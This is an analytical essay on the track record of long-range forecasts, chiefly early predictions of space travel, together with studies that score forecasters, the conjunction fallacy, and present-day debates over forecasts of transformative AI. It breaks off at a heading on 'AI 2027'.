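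One of Clarke's examples of failed nerve is A. W. Bickerton, a retired chemistry professor who in 1926 dismissed the "foolish idea" of shooting at the Moon. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive couldn't escape even with nothing to carry. Both figures were about right, but a rocket leaves most of its fuel behind on the way up, as Tsiolkovsky and Goddard had already explained in print. Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in March that year.

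Clarke cites the French philosopher Auguste Comte as an example of failed imagination. Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody would ever find out what the stars are made of. About 25 years later, chemists learned to identify elements from the lines in their light. Comte could not have known about this method, but he could have allowed that someone might find one. Clarke made the same kind of mistake when he gave his relay stations repair crews, because he designed the stations before anyone had made a transistor.

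The distinction is useful, but it is easier to apply in hindsight. In 1943 some of Britain's scientific advisers doubted reports of a large German rocket because they assumed it would burn a solid propellant like the ones they knew. The rocket, the V-2, burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. Liquid-fuelled rockets had been flying for 17 years, so the advisers' doubt looks like a failure of nerve, but they had never seen an engine of that size and could have argued that they lacked a key fact.

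Clarke's collection also can't show that denials are usually wrong, because he chose ones that events had overturned. People rarely collect doubts that proved right, such as those about Ganswindt's proposed 22-hour trip to Mars. A forecaster who never loses his nerve can also easily predict too much too soon. In a chart at the end of his book, Clarke predicted that people would land on other planets by 1980 and colonize them by 2000.

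### RAND's space panel

To get more than anecdotes from experts, the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, ran a Delphi study in 1963 and 1964. A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which participants see a summary of everyone's answers before they answer again. They never meet, so nobody can sway the others by being eloquent or famous. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) say they approached about 150 people, of whom 82 took part. Just over half of the participants worked for RAND as staff or consultants. Asimov and Clarke were among the outsiders.

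The researchers set up six panels, one of them on space. Panel members suggested future developments, then estimated how likely each one was in successive periods. From these estimates, the researchers worked out the year by which each member thought the chance of a development had reached 50 per cent. The panel's forecast was the median of those years. In the last two rounds, the researchers told members where the panel roughly agreed, asked dissenters for their reasons and shared those reasons with everyone.

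| Event | Median | Middle half of answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed craft able to inspect and destroy satellites | 1967 | 1967–1970 | First successful Soviet test in 1968 |
| Worldwide system of communication satellites | 1968 | 1967–1970 | 1969 |
| Rocket propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | 1980–2020 | Not yet |
| Commercial rocket travel between distant cities | 2000 | 1985–never | Not yet |
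| Fleet of crewed bombers in Earth orbit | 2500 | 1990–never | None |
| Military force on the Moon | Never | 1999–never | None |

Gordon and Helmer list the space events in order of median date, so the order limits the possible dates of some events. The first Moon landing falls between 1968 and 1970. A Mars landing falls no later than 1990, because it is listed before propellant production on the Moon. They also used the answers to describe the world in later years. In their description of 1984, the Moon has a permanent base and crews have already flown past Mars and Venus. By 2000, people have landed on Mars.

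The panel forecast the first six years very well. It was right about the Moon landing and communication satellites. Its biggest early mistake was expecting a Soviet crew to fly around the Moon before an American one, when the Soviet Union sent only uncrewed craft. At least half its members also sensibly thought no country would ever station a military force on the Moon, although the general in *Destination Moon* had made that idea sound urgent.

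Nearly all the panel's forecasts of what astronauts would do after 1970 were much too early. The panel also wrongly expected people to land on Mars before small uncrewed probes left the solar system. NASA launched Pioneer 10, the first probe to leave, in 1972. Much like the novelists, the specialists of 1964 underrated instruments, even though uncrewed craft had already reached the Moon and Venus.

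The experts were also too confident. Gordon and Helmer asked some panels, including the one on space, for the year by which they would be 90 per cent sure of an event. It was typically 1.8 times as far ahead as the year for even odds. For a lunar base with even odds by 1984, this gives

$$1964 + 1.8 \times 20 = 2000$$

On this rough estimate, a typical panel member would have been about 90 per cent sure of a permanent Moon base by 2000. The same calculation for a Mars landing, starting from even odds by 1990, reaches 90 per cent in about 2011.

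The forecasts went wrong abruptly because the later ones assumed that government funding would continue, but NASA's share of federal spending peaked only two years after the study came out. The early forecasts were partly reports of plans that a government was already paying for. The space experts agreed closely about events in the next fifteen years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to a "rather firm timetable" that the specialists expected to keep.

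### What the 82 experts did not agree on

Time's *The Futurists* greatly overstated the support for the space forecasts when it reported that "82 scientists agreed" on a permanent lunar base long before 2000 and on a landing on Mars. The 82 included economists, engineers and writers, and were spread across all six panels. The space panel averaged about 15 completed questionnaires per round. Only about a fifth of its participants answered all four rounds, and nearly half answered just one.

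The agreement was also partly a product of the method. When the researchers repeated a space question, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to about 63 per cent of its original width. People may converge because they have heard better reasons, or because they don't want to stand out. Changes in wording can also shift the answers. When the science panel first considered "popular use of personality control drugs", its median forecast was 2050. Two rounds later it was 1983, but by then the question was about widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous.

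Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, credits the study for RAND with predicting artificial organs, oral contraceptives and automatic translation. She also notes that the panel expected a world population of 8 billion in 2100, when there were already 7.8 billion people in 2020. The panel forecast 5.1 billion people for 2000, well below the existing trend. At the growth rate of the early 1960s, about 2 per cent a year, the total would have been roughly 6.5 billion, which is closer to the true figure of about 6.1 billion. The panel made the opposite error about space, where it extrapolated a boom that was about to end.

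One group of experts, the science panel, did consider gravity control, which powered most of the fictional ships of 1900, and estimated that it was about a century away. Gordon and Helmer wrote that they were surprised the panel hadn't rejected it outright.

### Mars recedes

Some people in 1964 were more cautious than RAND's panel. An article from that year, which Science News revisited half a century later, reported the view that a crewed Mars landing within 30-odd years was unrealistic without a much better way to launch huge loads or propel them between planets. This skeptical forecast was correct, but it has attracted far less attention than Woolley's.

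Official planners mostly sided with the optimists. The panel that advised President Nixon in 1969 wrote that NASA had the organization and technology to land people on Mars within 15 years. In 1986 a commission appointed by President Reagan proposed settlements on the Moon within 30 years as part of a $700 billion programme, according to NZPA-AP's *Long-range space projects revealed*. The National Space Society describes a book from the 1990s in which experts gave 2020 as the date for humans on Mars, and the latest guess was 2030.

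| Forecast made | Source | People at Mars by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | RAND's space panel | 1990 at the latest | Up to 26 |
| 1969 | Nixon's advisers | 1984 | 15 |
| 1990s | Experts in a book of predictions | 2020 | About 25 |
| 2010 | President Obama | Mid-2030s, in orbit only | About 25 |

The forecast from Nixon's advisers was conditional. They said what NASA could do if a president approved it, and no president did, so events never tested their claim. Still, the first three dates have all passed without anyone reaching Mars. The National Space Society says the delays happened because Mars is vastly harder to reach than the Moon and nobody with enough money has yet decided to go.

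### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts, including those about AI. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they owe their fame to entertaining fiction, whereas studying people famous for having been right would bias the results.

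Arb's researchers gathered 475 files of the three men's essays, books and interviews, which amounted to about a third of their nonfiction. They left the fiction out altogether, so no story counted as a forecast. They searched the files for predictions, partly with software and partly by hand, and contractors judged whether each had come true. The researchers also graded how hard each prediction had been at the time, on a scale of five:

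1. Already generally known
2. The consensus of experts
3. Speculative, but in line with the trend
4. Ahead of the trend, or oddly detailed
5. Prescient, with no trend to go on

Asimov got about half of his predictions right, Clarke did about as well, and Heinlein got closer to 35 per cent. The project took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers five dollars for each spreadsheet cell they could get changed.

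Asimov's best-known forecasts come from a 1964 essay about the year 2014. He wrote that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by then, although a crewed expedition would be in preparation. He took part in the RAND study the same year, and his Mars forecast was more accurate than that of its space panel. But he was too optimistic about the Moon, where he predicted there would be colonies that people on Earth could telephone.

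Karnofsky concluded that the overall record looked "fine". Most of the predictions he considered were about events at least 30 years away. Asimov's success rate impressed him because so many of the predictions were detailed and far from obvious. He thought Clarke's correct predictions were less impressive, and many of Clarke's others were too technical about rocketry for him to score with confidence. He judged Heinlein's record bad. Some of Heinlein's successes were predictions that certain things, such as time travel, would not happen. Heinlein also predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that it probably wouldn't.

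This judgement depends on reading the predictions as well as counting them. A forecaster can score 100 per cent by making only safe predictions, such as that nobody will travel in time, so a success rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were. Arb's scale is meant to measure that difficulty, but the graders already knew what had happened, so hindsight bias may have affected their grades.

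### Heinlein's list for the year 2000

In 1949 Heinlein wrote a list of predictions for 2000, and people still argue about how to score it. In *Robert Heinlein's Famous Predictions*, the science fiction writer John C. Wright defends the list against a critic who called it laughably inaccurate in 1997. Much of the disagreement about the space predictions is over what a few of the sentences mean.

| Heinlein's prediction | Generous reading | Strict reading |
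|---|---|---|
| Interplanetary travel is yours when you pay for it | Right, since money was the main obstacle | Wrong, since nobody could buy a trip in 2000 |
| Mankind will have explored the solar system | Right, since probes had visited every planet but Pluto | Wrong, since people had gone only to the Moon |
| Nobody can repel an attack from outer space | Right, since no reliable defence existed | Untested, since no such attack came |
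| The first starship will be under construction | Wrong | Wrong |
| Explorers will find intelligent life on Mars | Wrong | Wrong |
| Physicists will make gravity control a major aim | Wrong | Wrong |

Heinlein gets three out of six on the generous reading and none on the strict one. His wording fits either reading, but he almost certainly had people in mind. He wrote many novels in which people live on other planets, and in 1965, when probes had already begun exploring the solar system, he reaffirmed his prediction about exploring it. The line about paying deserves more credit, because in it he at least raises the question of money.

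In the same list, Heinlein correctly predicted a telephone small enough to carry in a handbag, which was common by 2000. Like Asimov, he was more accurate about machines that people could buy for themselves than about expeditions that governments had to fund.

### Why other scorers found much less

The software engineer Dan Luu chose forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and reached a far harsher verdict. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10 per cent. Several others had made too few clear predictions for him to give them a percentage.

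Two of them wrote about space. Gerard O'Neill, the physicist who campaigned for colonies in orbit, tried to avoid the usual mistakes by backing technologies that other futurists had neglected. Luu thinks he exaggerated the evidence for those technologies, and gives very low ratings to the predictions that are old enough to check. The designer Buckminster Fuller argued that keeping people on the Moon for a year would require packing all their services into a black box of about 500 pounds, after which nobody on Earth would need sewers or mains water. The International Space Station recycles most of its water, but its equipment weighs far more than Fuller's box, and cities still depend on sewers and mains water.

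Kurzweil's score depends heavily on who does the scoring. Peter Diamandis, an admirer, counted 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", for a score of 86 per cent. Luu checked the list Diamandis had cited and got 7 per cent. Karnofsky, relying on two other assessments, called Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

Vague predictions account for some of the variation between scorers. Suppose a futurist makes 100 predictions, of which 20 are clearly right, 20 are clearly wrong and 60 are too vague to settle. A scorer who leaves out the vague ones gets

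$$\frac{20}{20 + 20} = 50\%$$

while one who counts them as failures gets 20 per cent, and a sympathetic one who counts them as successes gets 80 per cent. All three could agree about every single prediction.

Luu looked for habits that separated good forecasters from bad ones. The bad ones knew their subjects only at the level of "cocktail party" talk, and they didn't examine their past mistakes. They applied one or two big ideas to every subject, usually including the idea that some trend would keep accelerating. The better ones knew a field deeply. The programmer Steve Yegge, for example, scored 50 per cent on predictions about his own industry. But Luu chose his successful forecasters from memory, after his list of futurists had produced none, and he acknowledges that this could introduce bias. His explanation of why some forecasters succeed is therefore less secure than his evidence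 that the futurists did badly.

Luu avoided other people's evaluations until he had nearly finished his own. When he read them, he largely agreed with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose book *Superforecasting* draws on forecasters working mostly outside their own fields. The best of them made up for their lack of expertise by studying the data closely. Luu was less impressed by some writers who stress the importance of the far future, and accused them of overstating evidence in the same way as Kurzweil.

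Luu's results don't contradict Arb's, because no forecaster appears in both sets. Still, readers would think that half of all long-range predictions come true if they saw only Arb's study, and that hardly any do if they saw only Luu's.

### Deadlines, prototypes and the rules of scoring

Fye and colleagues (2013) checked technology forecasts that named a year. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year. About 38 or 39 per cent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those looking further. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports these results in its review of earlier work.

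Under that rule, forecasts can fail by being too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. In 1945 Clarke put his relay stations about half a century ahead, or around 1995. A margin of 30 per cent is 15 years, so the stations would have had to appear between 1980 and 2010. The first satellite to stay fixed over one point on Earth was launched in 1964, so Clarke's forecast would count as a failure, even though it is one of the most admired in the history of spaceflight.

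Kott and Perconti, who worked for the US Army's research laboratory, used a different rule and got a much better result. They gathered 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts and could give partial credit. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and tested a full prototype, offered the system for sale or used it, even as an experiment. Almost all the judges counted the forecast of robotic scout vehicles as true, and most gave half credit to the forecast of a combat aircraft with tilting rotors. Kott and Perconti describe the forecasts' overall accuracy as "quite high".

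One of the five sources is a military adventure novel that Ralph Peters published in 1991 and set in 2020. Kott and Perconti took 12 forecasts from it and wrote of its "uncanny accuracy". They suggest that Peters forecast well because he was an Army intelligence officer when he wrote it. His novel shows that fiction can forecast accurately, but he had access to planners that Griffith and Heinlein lacked.

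The two studies don't show that soldiers forecast better than everyone else. The Army's rule deliberately ignores whether anybody chose to buy the technology, and prototypes appear long before widespread use. The rule also doesn't penalize early arrival. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge, which probably raised the score too. Many of the forecasts described equipment from the judges' own institution, and it is hard to know how much that mattered.

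Scores depend on the subject of the forecasts as well as the rules for judging them. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000, including permanent installations on the Moon. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind the list. Open Philanthropy reports that about 45 per cent came true. A 2002 review by Richard Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, but fewer than half were correct in every other field.

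The early space novelists most conspicuously missed computers. By 1967, chips had been getting cheaper and better for several years, so Kahn and Wiener had a trend to follow, and it happened to continue for the rest of the century. Kott and Perconti also found a large difference in accuracy between forecasts about technologies that handle information and forecasts about those with physical effects. Anyone who judges a forecast about rockets by a general success rate may therefore be relying mainly on what happened to computers.

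### Luke Muehlhauser's doubts

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting in 2019 and concluded that we can learn surprisingly little from it. Many old forecasts, including Heinlein's, are too imprecise to judge, and few come with a probability. Kahn and Wiener's book comes closer than most to meeting these standards, but Open Philanthropy says it is unclear how far they meant it as a forecast.

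The missing baseline is a more serious problem. To say that a forecaster has skill, you need to know how well someone without it would have done. Someone who knew nothing about space and answered "not by 2000" to all six events in the table from the RAND study would have been right about four. The panel's medians were also right about four, if a median of 1990 or 2000 counts as a "yes". The panel foresaw the communication satellites and anti-satellite weapons that the guesser would have missed, but it was wrong about lunar propellant and passenger rockets, which the guesser would have got right.

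Muehlhauser also notes that forecasters often have little reason to care about accuracy. RAND's experts lost nothing when there was no lunar base by 1984. Government forecasters can have stronger incentives, but these don't always favor accuracy. New Space Economy's *brycetech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026) revisits a review of old forecasts that the consultancy Tauri Group did for the US Department of Defense in 2012. It notes that the department's forecasts influence which research it funds and when it invests in new technology. An engineer who expects a technology to arrive soon may also be seeking funding to build it.

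Open Philanthropy commissioned a further study, in which Mullins set out to check at least 400 long-term forecasts and test whether their method, subject or time span made them more likely to succeed. A sample that large can reveal patterns that don't show up in the forecasts of three science fiction writers. But it can't show what an informed reader in 1964 would have thought of each forecast, unless somebody wrote that down at the time.

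## What these errors imply for forecasts of future technology

Even a complete scorecard of old forecasts would leave open how far to trust new ones. People who hear about the Moon cannon and the airship to Venus often draw a sceptical conclusion, which runs like this:

1. Thoughtful people who pictured space travel mostly got it wrong.
2. They got it wrong because of the limits of their time, both in what anyone knew and in what everyone took for granted.
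3. We have limits of the same kind.
4. Therefore our pictures of future technology deserve little trust.

This is an argument from past cases to a present one, so it can be persuasive without being a proof.

### How well the premises hold

The record looks better once it includes people who meant to forecast. Tsiolkovsky correctly chose the rocket as the vehicle for space travel in 1903, RAND's panel came close to the date of the Moon landing in 1964, and about half of Asimov's predictions were right. Le Guin would exclude the novelists altogether. A sceptic can accept all this and still ask how a reader in 1903 could have known to believe Tsiolkovsky rather than Ganswindt, Griffith or Wells. If one picture of the future in twenty is right and nobody can tell which, readers should give each about a 5 per cent chance of being right.

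Readers could tell, to some extent, which fictional methods of space travel would fail. The law of acceleration rules out the cannon, the conservation of energy rules out cavorite, and thin air rules out the airship. A reader who made those checks in 1903 would have been left with the rocket, or with nothing if they shared Gostkowski's mistake about recoil.

The limits of the time explain Clarke's repair crews but not Verne's cannon, which a calculation could have ruled out. We are probably making mistakes like Verne's too, but we can catch them by doing the calculations. Forecasters can only leave room for inventions that nobody has made yet. Verne's mistake is therefore a better reason to check forecasts than to ignore them.

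The failed forecasts are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because a single cause often explains more than one of them. The fall in government funding made several of RAND's later forecasts wrong, and the predictions of crewed relay stations, observatories and spy stations all relied on one assumption about electronics.

Whether we have the same limits depends on the technology. In 1865 nobody had built anything that could leave the atmosphere. In 1945 Clarke could reason from the V-2, and he chose the right orbit for communications satellites but wrongly expected them to need crews. By 1964 rockets had put people into orbit, and funding was the main thing forecasters could still misjudge. Forecasters whose subject already works in a rough form are closer to the position of those in 1964 than those in 1865. Sceptics can answer that every generation thinks itself better placed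 than the last, and that RAND's 1964 panel was badly overconfident despite having the best information of the three.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion applies to every picture of the future, including one like Woolley's in 1956, in which things stay much as they are. Someone who believes none of the stories about the Moon should still be unsure whether anybody will go.

### Ten details and five routes

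A story about the future comes true only if all its details do. If it has ten details, each with an 80 per cent chance and none affecting the others, the chance of the whole story is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

A goal needs only one method that works. With five independent methods, each with just a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^{5} \approx 0.67$$

Even if each part of a story is likely, all of them happening together may be unlikely. A goal that can be reached in several ways may be likely even if each way is doubtful, because only one has to work.

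Most people find it hard to feel that details make a story less probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The students chose the feminist bank teller 85 per cent of the time, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

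Perhaps the students took plain "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked another 119 students to rate how likely each statement was on a nine-point scale, a format that gives no reason to read it that way. This time 82 per cent rated the longer statement higher. Training helped, but 36 per cent of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the mistake.

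Professional forecasters make this error too. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Adding a second event cannot raise the probability, yet it more than tripled the estimate. Students put the chance of a flood drowning more than a thousand people somewhere in North America at 2.2 per cent, but at 3.1 per cent when the question specified an earthquake in California as the cause.

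Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the invasion supplies a reason for the break. People find it easier to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than how likely both events are, and the first probability, which is higher, stays in their minds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), adds in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group in Istanbul saw only one statement, so nobody could have read the shorter one as meaning a break without an invasion. He invites readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds. The error shrinks when people count cases, so it may help to ask in how many of 100 possible futures the whole story would come true.

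Pessimists also often err by finding a flaw in one design and concluding that nobody will reach the goal, according to *Technology Forecasting* by the essayist Gwern Branwen. Branwen compares the future to a "garden of forking paths", in which many routes can lead to the same goal. A critic of the Wright brothers could have shown that their methods would never lead to flight like a bird's, but would have been wrong to infer that people would never fly. Balloons, propellers, jets and helicopters all turned out to work. To be sure that nobody will reach a goal, a critic has to rule out every route, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

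Branwen says the Manhattan Project and Apollo both pursued several methods at once. The Manhattan Project is the better example, because it built plants for several ways of separating uranium, as well as reactors to make plutonium. NASA compared its lunar landing plans on paper and built hardware for only one, though it paid two firms to develop competing descent engines for the lander. *Technology Forecasting* also allows for exceptions, where physical law may forbid the goal itself or every route may pass through the same difficult step.

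Both calculations assume independence, which is rare. Suppose that a space programme's ten details depend on its budget. There is a 75 per cent chance that the budget holds, and then each detail has a 95 per cent chance. If the budget collapses, each has a 35 per cent chance. Overall, each detail still has an 80 per cent chance, but the chance of all ten is now

$$0.75 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.25 \times 0.35^{10} \approx 0.45$$

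A shared cause has the opposite effect on routes. Suppose there is an even chance that anyone will provide money. With money, each of five routes has a 40 per cent chance, and without it none has any. Each route still has a 20 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to

$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.6^{5}) \approx 0.46$$

| Chance of success, in per cent | Independent | Shared budget | All succeed or fail together |
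|---|---|---|---|
| Ten details at 80 per cent, all needed | 11 | 45 | 80 |
| Five routes at 20 per cent, one needed | 67 | 46 | 20 |

Small errors in the estimated probabilities also compound. If a technology requires ten independent steps, each with a 98 per cent chance of success, its overall chance is 82 per cent, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 80 per cent will put it at 11 per cent. An enthusiast can make the opposite error by listing twenty independent routes to a technology and giving each a 5 per cent chance, which implies a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If each route's real chance is 1 per cent, that figure should be 18 per cent.

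### The Moon without the cannon

By 1908 novelists and inventors had proposed at least five ways to reach other worlds: a gun, an airship, a gravity shield, a giant magnet and a rocket. A reader who gave each an independent 20 per cent chance of working would have put the chance of a Moon voyage at 67 per cent. That reader would have been right to expect a voyage but wrong to count all five methods towards it, because only the rocket could have carried living passengers to the Moon.

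Branwen's point applies better within rocketry. Engineers could choose between several fuels, stage arrangements and landing plans, and two countries were trying, so one country's Moon rocket could work even though the other's failed. Proving that Verne's cannon would kill its passengers rules out the trip as he described it, but doesn't show that people could never reach the Moon.

Even if we ignore the propellers, the earl and the honeymoon in Griffith's novel, its forecast that people will go to Venus has not come true in 125 years. Anyone who cites Apollo to show that a predicted goal can be reached by a different method has chosen a goal that was funded. Every method needs funding, so even with a hundred excellent designs, the chance of reaching a goal can't exceed the chance that somebody will fund it.

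### Fiction as evidence

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complained that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, people usually answered with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He thinks that although they didn't believe these stories, they treated them as historical cases, as if the events had happened on another planet.

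A novelist has to choose one future. The characters can be ignorant of what will happen, but the author can't write that the hero carried a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent. Authors also choose events for their drama. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and no successor. Such an extinction might be more likely than a war against robots that the heroes win, but it would be dull to watch.

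Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers would not add much intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then remembered that the character was fictional.

He worries most that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imaginations. Anyone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one possibility out of a vast number with almost no evidence for it. Verne's complaint about Wells is a good example from spaceflight. Verne compared his cannon with Wells's cavorite in the same year that Tsiolkovsky published the case for the rocket.

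Stories can still be useful to forecasters. Tversky and Kahneman distrust scenarios as a way to estimate probabilities, but they grant that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on how likely it is. Writing a story also exposes gaps, because the author has to get the characters from one scene to the next. Wells worked out cavorite's side effects, and asking how anyone would learn what the Gun Club's empty shell found reveals a gap in a plan that otherwise seems complete.

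A detailed story also gives readers claims they can check. Verne included so many details that his novel was almost certain to be wrong as a whole, but those details gave Oberth figures to test in the work that led him to the rocket.

Yudkowsky could accept all of this, since he objects to using stories as evidence about what will happen. In practice, though, it is hard to use the questions a story raises and ignore its plot. Many of the analysts in Istanbul had used scenarios in their work, yet as a group they judged the more detailed story more probable.

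### Tyler Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen has used the sceptical argument against long-range AI forecasters. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, quotes Cowen asking, "how good were past thinkers at predicting the future?" Cowen added that looking only at people famous for having been right would be cheating. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and he commissioned Arb's study of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein partly in reply.

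Karnofsky thinks that today's AI forecasts should be better than the three novelists' predictions. Researchers have surveyed hundreds of AI specialists and spent thousands of hours on reports, and many of the forecasters have practised putting probabilities on their beliefs. The novelists, he says, were mostly guessing off the cuff. But he thinks that even forecasts no better than Asimov's or Heinlein's would be good enough to justify taking such an important possibility seriously.

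However, effort does not guarantee accuracy. RAND's panel also put effort into its forecasts, and its answers implied a permanent Moon base by 1984. The argument from importance is stronger, because a modest chance of an enormous change deserves attention. But it is hard to estimate that chance from past success rates, which could support almost any figure for a single bold claim. On the predictions that Arb graded as most difficult, Clarke got 14 of 24 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17.

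Cowen went further the following year in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), where he recommends "radical agnosticism". He writes that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuels had much idea where they would lead, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI. He concludes that every specific scenario is unlikely, including human extinction. He also thinks that destruction is easier to describe than a future whose parts all work together, so the longer people argue about the future, the more pessimistic they become. Like Popper, he doubts that anyone can predict the effects of knowledge that people don't yet have.

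The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, that complete uncertainty is no reason to expect a good outcome. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile alien starship approaching, not knowing what it would do would reassure nobody. Listing a hundred possible motives and giving each a 1 per cent chance would not help, because the writer can make the list any length.

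Alexander also shows how much a forecast about AI depends on the comparison chosen. AI looks safe when compared with the major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed off humanity, but deadly when compared with more intelligent human species, each of which, by his account, wiped out the one before it. He put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent. Daily Nous (2023) made a different objection, that calling AI's effects as unpredictable as fire's is itself a bold prediction.

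Alexander is right that not knowing what AI will do doesn't make it safe, but Cowen also has other reasons for going ahead. He argues that the quiet decades are ending whatever anyone decides, and that AI at least offers large benefits in return for the upheaval. He also supports work on making AI safe.

Cowen's remark about pessimism is harder to assess. Tversky and Kahneman's results suggest that a vivid story of destruction will seem more probable than it is. But a bare claim of disaster includes few details, which makes it easy to state and may also make it more probable, because it could come true in many ways. Judging its probability requires examining those ways, which is the kind of argument Cowen wants people to stop having.

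### Ten conditions for 2043

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at a drug company, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, did examine them in detail. They entered a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45 per cent. Transformative AI here means AI that can do nearly all valuable work at about the cost of a human or less. Their 2023 paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, lists ten conditions and estimates the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have come true.

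| Condition | Chance (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Good enough algorithms | 60 |
| A way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40 |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for a human's work | 16 |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60 |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46 |
| No derailment by regulation | 70 |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90 |
| No derailment by war | 70 |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90 |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95 |
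| All ten | 0.4 |

They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", a danger critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's article of that name gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best an even chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75 per cent. Passing four stages had shown that Trump was a strong candidate, but it is hard to imagine in advance having learned that.

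Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, so a wrong answer must come from wrong inputs or from including steps the outcome didn't require. Yudkowsky nonetheless advises against ever using the method. He had criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimates of the chance of reviving frozen bodies, and Kaufman replied in *The multiple stage fallacy* that his figures were already conditional.

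Allyn-Feuer and Sanders respond to both criticisms. They cite Branwen's essay and say they kept the steps general enough to cover different kinds of AI. They also adjusted for success at earlier steps. They assume that in a world on the way to transformative AI, companies build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but war and regulation also become more likely.

Events since then have mostly gone against their estimates for software. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating the AI company Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the main figures. Since October 2025 the company's models have improved on a combined set of tests about 1.9 times as fast as before, though other assumptions about the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guesses that AI itself now accounts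 for some 80 per cent of the speed-up, but this is very uncertain, and the public version of the report leaves out some of the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review of another early forecast, says that even 2043 "now feels on the late side".

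Software alone doesn't rescue the forecast, however. With the first two conditions in the table at 95 per cent, the product is still only 1.5 per cent. But faster software would probably change other conditions as well. The five about derailments and delay multiply to 38 per cent over some twenty years. If transformative AI took only five years and the risk were steady, that figure would be

$$0.38^{5/20} \approx 0.78$$

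The total would then be about 3 per cent, and raising the chance of low running costs from 16 to 60 per cent would bring it to about 12. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could fairly object that the risk would not be steady, since they expect AI to provoke wars and regulation. Robots, chip factories and power plants are also still separate obstacles. Their estimate of less than 1 per cent now looks much too low, but their deadline is still sixteen years away.

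### *AI 2027*, a forecast told as a story

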